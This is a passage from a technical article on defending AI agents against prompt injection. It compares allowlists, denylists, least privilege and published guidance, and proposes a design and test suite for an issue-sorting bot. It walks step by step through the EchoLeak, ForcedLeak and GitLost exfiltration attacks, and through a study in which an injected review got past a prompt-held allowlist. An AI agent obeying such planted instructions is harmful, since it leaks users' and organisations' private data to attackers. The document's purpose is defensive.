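| Gemini Pro | 95.7% | 37.6% | 92.0% | 74.1% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 31.4% | 86.8% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9% | 34.8% | 90.9% | 87.1% | 83.2% |

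All four models are now obsolete, and a current model might well ignore the story about aliens. AirGapAgent's advantage does not depend on how the model responds to the story, because a model cannot look up a field it never received. But it can sometimes guess what the field contains. The minimiser withheld the user's gender in 73 per cent of the cases where it should have, but the agent kept it private in only 39 per cent when it answered in its own words. Bagdasarian and colleagues note that a model can infer gender from an email address. Designers therefore also have to consider what a model could infer from the permitted fields.

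The minimiser also needs a precise description of the task. When the researchers told it only the general area, such as "recommend", and not that the user wanted film ideas, the share of private information it withheld fell from 96.8 to 68.6 per cent, even without an attack. Some of the answers treated as correct were debatable, because Gemini Ultra had produced them and the researchers had only checked them. One allowed a recruiter to learn an applicant's holiday preferences, on the grounds that employers have to plan shifts.

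Bagdasarian and colleagues rejected a fixed table of permitted fields because it would not scale to new tasks and unstructured data. But in their test, six fields, including religious beliefs and the social security number, were inappropriate for all eight tasks. Ordinary code could have withheld those six every time, leaving the model to decide only about the other 20.

This design assumes that the profile is trustworthy. If the profile includes emails or notes that outsiders wrote, an injection can reach the minimiser after all and make it release more data. A safer version would give the minimiser only the field names and let ordinary code copy the values.

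### Three abilities that are dangerous together

Some agents need private data and also have to read text written by strangers. If such an agent can also send information out, it has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can then put instructions in the untrusted text that tell the agent to send them the private data. If any one of the three conditions is missing, this kind of theft fails, even if the model obeys the injected instructions.

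The original issue sorter has all three. Its maintainers could remove any one of them, at a price.

| What they remove | How | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Block access to the private tracker | Find duplicates among unfixed security holes |
| Untrusted text | Set the minimum level to "approved" | Sort strangers' issues |
| The way out | Post only sentences written beforehand | Ask a reporter about an unusual fault |

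Willison thinks the route by which data could leave the system is generally the easiest thing to remove. He objects to defences that only make successful attacks rarer, because in security "99% is a failing grade" when attackers can search for the remaining 1 per cent.

Private data can leak through less obvious channels than a comment or an email. Suppose an injection makes a model include an image in its answer, with a customer's phone number at the end of the image's web address. When the browser displays the answer, it requests the image from that address. The server's owner can then read the phone number in the log, even if no image exists and nobody has clicked on anything.

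An allowlist of destinations can prevent this. Many websites use a Content Security Policy, which tells the browser which domains it may load images and other parts of a page from. The browser refuses requests to any other domain, so the injection may succeed, but the phone number isn't sent to the attacker. In each of the next three incidents, though, the data left through a channel the operator had permitted.

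### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack passed one control after another:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email. Microsoft's detector looked for text that addressed the assistant, but this email read like a request to its human recipient.
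2. When the employee later asked Copilot about something related, Copilot retrieved the email and followed it, putting private information into a web address in its answer. A filter removed links from answers, but only those in the usual Markdown format. The attacker had asked for another valid format, which gives the address separately at the end.
3. The address belonged to an image, so the employee's browser would request it automatically.
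4. The Content Security Policy blocked unknown domains, but it permitted a Microsoft Teams service that fetches previews of other web pages. The image's address pointed to this service and named the attacker's server as the page to fetch.

The detector and the link filter were both denylists, and each failed because the attacker used a form it didn't recognise. The browser applied the allowlist correctly, but the permitted Microsoft service it contacted then forwarded the data to an address the allowlist would have blocked.

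Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and said that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection stealing data from a product in real use, though only researchers are known to have carried out the attack. It is usually described as "zero-click" and did not require the employee to open a link, but the employee did have to use Copilot before anything happened.

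According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now removes links in the second format and embedded images from incoming emails, which extends the denylist. It also reportedly lets customers keep outside emails away from Copilot in certain contexts. Customers who do this lose some useful answers, but the restriction also works against wordings and link formats that nobody has thought of yet.

### ForcedLeak

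Salesforce's Agentforce lets businesses run agents on their customer records. Noma Security found that a stranger could steal some of those records through a public web form. Businesses use these forms to collect details from potential customers, such as the conference attendees in SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*.

The form had a free-text description field that accepted up to 42,000 characters, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). That is 14 times the length of the 3,000-character issue in the earlier calculation, which left an attacker plenty of room to surround an injection with ordinary text. The injection had no effect until an employee asked the agent to process the new enquiry. The agent then followed both the employee's request and the attacker's instructions, collecting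 information about other potential customers and putting it into the address of an image.

Salesforce's allowlist of domains included `my-salesforce-cms.com`. Dataconomy (2025) reports that this domain's registration had expired, so anyone could buy it. Salesforce had presumably listed the domain because it trusted the owner, but a domain can change owners and keep its name. A program could check every day that each domain on such a list still belongs to the expected owner, and remove any whose registration is about to expire.

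Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce regained control of the domain and, as The Hacker News (2025) reports, stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. The restriction took effect on 8 September, and Noma published its findings later that month.

Restricting the destinations fixed the route by which data left but did not stop the model from following strangers' instructions. In April 2026 the OECD, which keeps a public register of AI incidents, recorded further data leaks through prompt injection in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) attributes the leaks to flaws in both products and says they occurred despite patches and safety mechanisms.

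### GitLost

*GitLost*, Levi's July 2026 report for Noma, describes an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows that ran whenever somebody assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body, could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and could post a public comment. It therefore had all three parts of the trifecta before anyone attacked it, and the attack needed no forwarding service or expired domain.

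The researchers opened an issue that looked like a sales manager's notes from a customer meeting. The requests in it included a question about a private repository's README file, its introductory document. After an automated rule assigned the issue, the agent fetched the file and posted its contents as a public comment. A field allowlist would not have helped, because the agent was supposed to read the title and body.

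Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model refused the request when it stood alone, but complied when one connecting word made it look like part of the existing task. The repositories belonged to Noma, so the demonstration exposed no other organisation's data.

People disagree about who was at fault for GitLost. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* treats it as a defect in GitHub's product. Expert Insights puts more of the blame on a workflow with excessive permissions. GitHub did not respond to The Register's request for comment, according to The Next Web's *GitLost*. Noma had proposed a documentation warning about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added one when The Next Web published its report.

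GitHub's documentation supports the view that the workflow was misconfigured. An agent can read other private repositories only if an operator sets up additional authentication, so it could not have had this access by default. When the operator creates a token for this, GitHub's instructions let them choose either selected repositories or "All repositories". Like the asterisk in the Codex workflow, the second option includes repositories that the organisation creates later. In June 2026, GitHub removed the need for a personal token in workflows that can use GitHub's temporary token, which gives operators one less reason to create a broad one.

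The operator could also have limited what the agent could read with the integrity filter's `repos` setting, an allowlist of repositories. GitHub Next lists "public" as one of the setting's values, and that value would have kept the private README away from the agent.

But an operator could have considered each permission separately and found nothing wrong, because the danger comes from combining access to private files with the ability to write public comments. A list that approves permissions one at a time cannot forbid that combination. FIDES can, because its second policy compares who may read the source with who will read the comment. The misconfiguration explains this leak, but GitHub's product could have prevented it anyway, since it already recorded where information came from and only failed to use that record to block anything.

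*GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GitHub made the system generally available for every repository on its site on 28 October 2026. By default, agents can only read, and separate jobs with their own permissions do the writing. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that these protections do not cover jobs a developer adds or write permission a developer gives the agent directly. Separate writing jobs would not have been enough to prevent GitLost, because the workflow was supposed to post a comment.

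### What a permitted destination can do

In all three incidents, someone had approved an entry for one purpose and an attacker used it for another.

| Incident | What the operator permitted | Likely purpose | What else it allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | A Microsoft Teams address | Show previews | Pass a request on to any server |
| ForcedLeak | A domain with Salesforce in its name | Load the company's own content | Deliver data to whoever bought the domain |
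| GitLost | A public comment | Answer the reporter | Publish anything the agent had read |

An allowlist trusts everything its entries can do, including things that its author never considered. Let *A* be the permitted destinations and *F*(*a*) the set of places to which destination *a* will pass data on. Information that leaves through the list can then reach

*A*\* = *A* ∪ *F*(*a*₁) ∪ *F*(*a*₂) ∪ …

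with one term for each entry, and further terms if those places pass the data on again. The Teams service would fetch any public address, so this one entry made *A*\* almost as large as the whole internet. A public comment has the same effect, because anyone can read it. Copilot's coding agent had this problem too, since its firewall had to permit GitHub, where outsiders can read whatever the agent posts.

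Whoever maintains the list therefore needs to know who controls each destination, who can read the data sent there and whether it forwards requests. Listing specific addresses instead of a whole domain often helps. For example, Microsoft could have allowed the Teams addresses that serve its own images but not the one that fetches other people's pages.

Limiting what the model can put in an address also helps. If the list fixes only the domain, an injection can still make the model add a 200-character path containing nearly 200 characters of private text. If the model can only pick one of 50 products and ordinary code builds the address, the choice carries less than 6 bits, so even an attacker who controlled the destination would learn very little from a single request.

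### A list in the prompt and a list in code

A developer can also write the allowlist into the system prompt and tell the model to refuse everything else. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, tested such a list on seven models. They built a concert website with an assistant that could fetch any web address. The same machine ran an administrative service containing users' personal details, which the assistant could reach but outsiders could not.

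The list in the prompt contained the permitted addresses and events. The list blocked every attack on every model when the attacker typed requests directly to the assistant. The researchers then planted an injection in a concert review, which the assistant would read when an innocent user asked about the event. In the review, they claimed that the administrative address was now on the list.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without the list (of 10) | With the list in the prompt (of 10) |
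|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-oss | 5 | 0 |
| The other five | 0 | 0 |

The attack on Llama 3.3 succeeded in all ten trials with the allowlist, which shows that a model can read a clear allowlist and still visit a forbidden address. The increase from 6 successes without the list to 10 with it does not prove that the list made matters worse. The injection used against the list contained extra text to get round it, so the two columns may report different attacks. The trials also ran one after another in a single conversation, and even if they had been independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

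The zero success rates are encouraging but limited evidence. Five of the six models that resisted every attack with the list had also done so without it, so only the result for GPT-oss suggests that the list helped. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also did not try to optimise their attack against particular models. An attack with a true success rate of 20 per cent would still fail in all of ten independent attempts about one time in nine.

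If the list of permitted addresses is only in the prompt, a stranger can write a review claiming that the list has changed, and the model may act on that claim. Code that checks each address against the list before fetching it prevents this, because text in the review cannot change the list. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the application build each address itself from a checked event identifier. If the application has to accept whole addresses, it should convert each one to a standard form before comparing it with the list. It should also check any redirect, because a permitted page can redirect to a forbidden one. The operator can also set the network to block connections from the assistant to any destination the operator has not approved, including private services on the same machine.

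Code enforces an allowlist as written, including its mistakes. EchoLeak and ForcedLeak both got past browser-enforced allowlists because the lists permitted too much. But maintainers can find such a mistake by examining the list and what its entries do, without having to predict how a model will respond to every possible review.

For the issue sorter, a single rule in code would cover the combination that made GitLost possible. If an agent has read anything from the private tracker during a run, the program holds the agent's public comments until a maintainer approves them. This will delay some harmless comments, including every one that follows a search for duplicates that finds none. But injected text cannot override the rule, and maintainers don't have to work out which sentences in a comment came from the tracker before the rule takes effect.

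## What published guidance recommends

A rule in code that holds back public comments is the kind of safeguard David C recommends in his post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He advises designers to focus on limiting what a system can do, because they cannot count on keeping hostile text away from the model. Other publishers give more advice about the text itself, and some of it conflicts with his.

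Published guidance on forms and databases largely agrees that programs should accept only what is expressly allowed. *Validate All Inputs* (2018), from the security non-profit OWASP, tells developers to list the fields a form may set. An entry in MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, as republished by Radical Notion, advises rejecting anything that doesn't strictly conform to specifications, including records with missing or extra inputs. For example, a field for colours should reject "boat" even though the word contains only letters. The entry warns that a program looking only for bad input will probably miss some, especially when the code's environment changes, as it does when a supplier adds fields. NCC Group's *The disadvantages of a blacklist-based approach to input validation* adds that a denylist can create heavy work for developers and give their employer a false sense of security.

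According to OWASP's general advice on validation, quoted in ipsec.pl's *Input validation of free-form Unicode text in Python*, free-text fields are the most difficult to validate. The article describes the rest of that advice as vague.

### Seven documents compared

OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* lists pattern matching among its "primary defenses". Google's *Mitigate prompt injection attacks*, written for Android developers, advises against relying on "brittle 'bad word' lists" and recommends putting delimiters around outside text and escaping any copy of the delimiter inside it. Salesforce's *Validate User-Controlled Data Added to a Prompt* suggests setting permitted characters or words and a maximum length, and says to leave out data that fails these checks. GitHub's *Under the hood* describes the limits built into GitHub Agentic Workflows. The table also includes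 David C's post, Microsoft's security report and Red Hat's guide to protective controls. A dash in the table means that the document makes no clear recommendation.

| Publisher | Allowlists | Pattern matching | Detectors | Marking | Typed outputs | Least privilege | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | – | Yes | Lists guardrail software | Yes | Checks for patterns and length | Yes | Yes, if the text looks risky |
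| David C | – | Advises caution | With reservations | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | By a warning in the system prompt | – | Yes | – |
| Android Developers | – | Advises against | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for risky actions |
| Salesforce | Characters or words | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Red Hat | Tools | For secrets in answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for risky actions |
| GitHub | Destinations and kinds of change | For secrets and links in output | – | – | Fixed kinds of change | Yes | – |

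Least privilege is the most widely supported recommendation. For example, Android Developers recommends that an app that has permission to read a user's contacts should offer the model a tool for finding one contact by name instead of giving it the whole list.

OpenAI applies default-deny to the destinations its coding agent can reach. According to Willison, the agent has no internet access unless the user turns it on, and the user can then list permitted domains. The settings can also limit the agent to requests that fetch information. Even then, a request's URL can carry private text to a permitted domain, as it did in EchoLeak.

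Most of this advice is expert opinion. In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for language model applications, and prompt injection is still first. Cyber Security News reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents for this edition but based only about a quarter of the ranking on them and the rest on practitioners' votes.

### Whether pattern matching is worth its upkeep

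David C is wary of blocking known bad phrases because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. OWASP also warns in its cheat sheet that enough variation can defeat content filters, and cites an experiment in which repeated attempts eventually succeeded 89 per cent of the time against GPT-4o, now an old model. OWASP still uses a phrase filter as the first layer of its sample program.

That filter would be a poor choice for the issue sorter. Besides whole phrases, it looks for scrambled versions of six words, to catch attackers' deliberate misspellings. It counts a word as scrambled if it has the same first and last letters and the same letters between them in any order, so the correct spelling also matches. Since "system" is one of the six, the program refuses any report containing the words "operating system", and the reporter's operating system is one of the three details the issue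 sorter requests. A later cleaning step shortens any run of four or more identical characters to one, so "crashes above 10000 rows" becomes "crashes above 10 rows".

A developer could fix both faults, but the fixes take work and don't stop an injection that avoids the listed words. The cheat sheet's sample code for human approval has the same weakness. It adds one point for each risky word in the input and two for each risky phrase, and requires human approval only if the total reaches three. A polite request to find related reports and quote them scores zero. The Android Developers guidance ties approval to the action, so sending a message always needs the user's consent, even if the text that led to it looks harmless.

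Pattern lists are worth maintaining for text with a known format, such as control tokens and some credentials. For ordinary language, they are better used to alert people than to decide what the model reads. SC Media's summary of OWASP's advice includes using a filter this way, to flag attempts to override instructions.

### Whether input filtering is a security boundary

GitHub's *Validate all the things* (2022) calls input validation probably the best single habit for making software more secure, but also "only a secondary defense". MITRE gives it a larger role, at least when a separate parsing layer enforces a boundary between raw input and the data the program uses internally.

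The disagreement mostly disappears if "boundary" means a control that an outsider cannot defeat by choosing different words. Under that definition, a check that an issue number is an integer is a boundary, because no sentence can pass it. Code that leaves the branch name out of the model's input is also a boundary. Phrase lists, detectors and delimiters are not, because whether they work depends on what the outsider writes.

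Red Hat's guide recommends detectors as part of the first of three layers, while *Beyond guardrails*, from Red Hat's research blog, argues that filtering text with a second model falls short. A project can follow both by using a detector without giving the agent any extra access because of it. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

### How much an agent may do at once

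Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" limits combinations of abilities. As OWASP's *Input threats* explains it, an agent should have no more than two of the following in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

This rule resembles Willison's trifecta, but its last item includes changes as well as messages, so it covers both sabotage and theft. OWASP allows all three abilities under human supervision, whereas Microsoft says a workflow should never have all three. If the issue sorter could read the private tracker but needed approval to post comments, it would satisfy OWASP's guidance but not Microsoft's.

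A bot with only two abilities can still do damage. Microsoft describes a bot on a copy of an open-source documentation project that could read the project's files and propose changes. An injection in an issue made the bot propose a page with hidden code. If someone had merged the page, the code would have stolen visitors' login sessions. The attack needed no private data from the project.

David C prefers a stricter rule, which came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Strangers cannot label issues in the example project, so a model that has read a stranger's issue should not be able to label issues either, although the Rule of Two would permit it. The issue sorter can meet the stricter rule if the model only suggests a label and ordinary code checks the suggestion and applies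 it.

### An ordered design for the issue sorter

Most of the recommendations are compatible if each is applied to the part of the record it suits. The design below is for the version that labels issues and asks for missing details.

| Step | What the program does | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Select fields | Copies the number, state, author's relation, title and body | Drops every other field |
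| 2. Check types | Requires a positive integer, the word "open", and text within a length limit | Holds the issue for a maintainer |
| 3. Test provenance | Works out who wrote the text and what the agent may do with it | Treats the author as a stranger |
| 4. Canonicalise | Converts the text to standard form, removes invisible characters and checks again | Holds the issue |
| 5. Mark and isolate | Sends only the title and body, between random delimiters, to a quarantined model that returns typed answers | Uses the label "unclear" and posts no comment |
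| 6. Restrict data and destinations | Keeps the private tracker out of reach and allows one label and one prepared comment per issue | Refuses the action |
| 7. Log refusals | Records every refusal in steps 1 to 6 | Stops until logging works again |

Step 2 departs from Salesforce's rule because leaving out a failed value is safe only when the task can do without it. The program therefore holds any issue that lacks a required field and processes the others. Step 2 should also apply Salesforce's length limit, since even a long bug report rarely needs the 42,000 characters that Salesforce's web form accepted in ForcedLeak.

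In step 3, the program can label each piece of text with one of the trust levels Red Hat suggests, such as "untrusted external" or "internal but user-generated". A maintainer's note that quotes a stranger's email would then have two levels, one for the note and one for the quotation, if somebody marked where the quotation begins.

SEI, a software research institute at Carnegie Mellon University, advises normalising text before validating it, and OpenSSF's *Canonicalize Input Before Validating* warns that attackers can use changes of encoding to bypass a check. Step 2 can still come before the normalisation in step 4 because it compares closed-type fields with an allowlist. If somebody writes "open" in full-width letters, the comparison fails and the program holds the issue. Only checks for forbidden characters or strings have to wait until step 4.

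GitHub's own system is an example of how to build step 6. Its designers assume that an agent will try to misuse whatever it can reach. The agent runs in a container, a closed-off part of the machine, and a separate program holds the key for the model so that the agent never has it. The agent can only propose changes. After it finishes, other code checks that each change is a permitted kind, enforces a maximum such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted links.

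The same system uses a denylist for files. It lets the agent read the machine's whole file system except for selected paths, which it covers with empty folders. GitHub explains that coding agents need many compilers and scripts, which would be hard to list. This reason does not apply to the issue sorter, because its quarantined model needs no files.

For step 7, OWASP recommends recording whether the program permitted or denied an action, and why, in storage that the agent cannot modify, and sending an alert when denials become frequent. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may give early warning. He suggests that a log might include the model's full input and output. For public issues, it is enough to log a link and a fingerprint of the exact version, which keeps the injection out of a log that another model might later summarise.

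Limiting how often an account may open issues also slows attacks. OWASP calculates that an attack needing 10,000 attempts would take about 167 hours at one attempt a minute. It acknowledges that attackers can avoid this delay by practising on the same or a similar model.

### Tests of default-deny

OWASP's cheat sheet tests its sample filter with known attack phrases and reports the share blocked. Several of those phrases match the filter's own list, so a high score is weak evidence that the filter would block new attacks. Red Hat suggests testing with fixed inputs, each with an expected decision to allow or deny. This suits default-deny much better because the correct decision doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

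| Test | Expected result | Likely fault if the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Add an unknown field containing a harmless test word | The prompt stays the same, and the log names the field | The program copies fields that nobody listed |
| Add the unknown field inside a permitted group | The same | One entry admits the whole group |
| Send a sentence as the issue number | No call to the model; the issue waits for a maintainer | The type check only warns |
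| Send a ninth word for the author's relation | The program treats the author as a stranger | The rule lists relations to refuse |
| Make the model return a label that is not on the list | The program applies "unclear" | The model can invent labels |
| Make the filter crash on one issue | No call to the model for that issue; the others continue | The program falls back on the raw record |
| Remove the allowlist file | No issue text reaches the model | A missing list counts as permission |
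| Set the clock past the expiry date of a permitted destination | The program refuses the connection and alerts the entry's owner | Nothing enforces the date |

Testers should look for the test word in the prompt and in outgoing requests. Its absence from the model's answer doesn't prove that the filter removed it, since a model can receive a word without repeating it. The tests also need a fixed delimiter, because random delimiters make every prompt different.

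The first test is one case of a general rule. If *P*(*r*) is the prompt that the program builds from a record *r*, then for every field *f* outside the allowlist and every value *v*,

*P*(*r* + {*f*: *v*}) = *P*(*r*)

A program can test the rule on thousands of random field names and values in a few minutes. The test cannot prove that the rule always holds, but code that copies five named fields is short enough for a person to read and confirm that it does. A phrase list cannot be tested this way, because nobody can say in advance what the right decision is for every sentence.

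A filter that refuses everything would pass most of these tests, so the set should also include an ordinary bug report that must get through and receive the right label. Red Hat recommends repeating tests whenever the prompts, model, sources or rules change. The project should also run them with the live system's settings, because a program can report a dropped field in testing but drop it silently in use, as Rails can.

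### Who reviews exceptions

Someone will eventually want the issue sorter to accept more than its lists allow. If a single issue fails a check and is held, any maintainer can release it after reading the source text, including anything the browser hides. The release should cover only the version they read.

A lasting change to a list needs more care. Red Hat advises treating such rules like production code, with versions, tests and reviews. One maintainer should therefore propose the change as a pull request, and another should approve it. If the change would let the agent reach the private tracker, the maintainers who handle security reports should also have to approve it, because they know what a leak would reveal. The agent must not be able to approve changes or edit the list.

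Each request should name one field, account or destination, never a whole category, and specify who can write to it, who can read from it and when the permission ends. The reviewer has to compare the requested permission with what the agent can already do, because the leak in GitLost came from a combination of permissions.

When an exception expires, access should stop unless someone renews the exception. A warning a week earlier gives the maintainers time to decide. If they keep renewing the same exception, the allowlist probably lacks something the task needs, and they should look for a narrower way to supply it. For example, if maintainers repeatedly let the agent read branch names to learn which version a fix is for, they could add a version menu to the issue form and keep branch names blocked.
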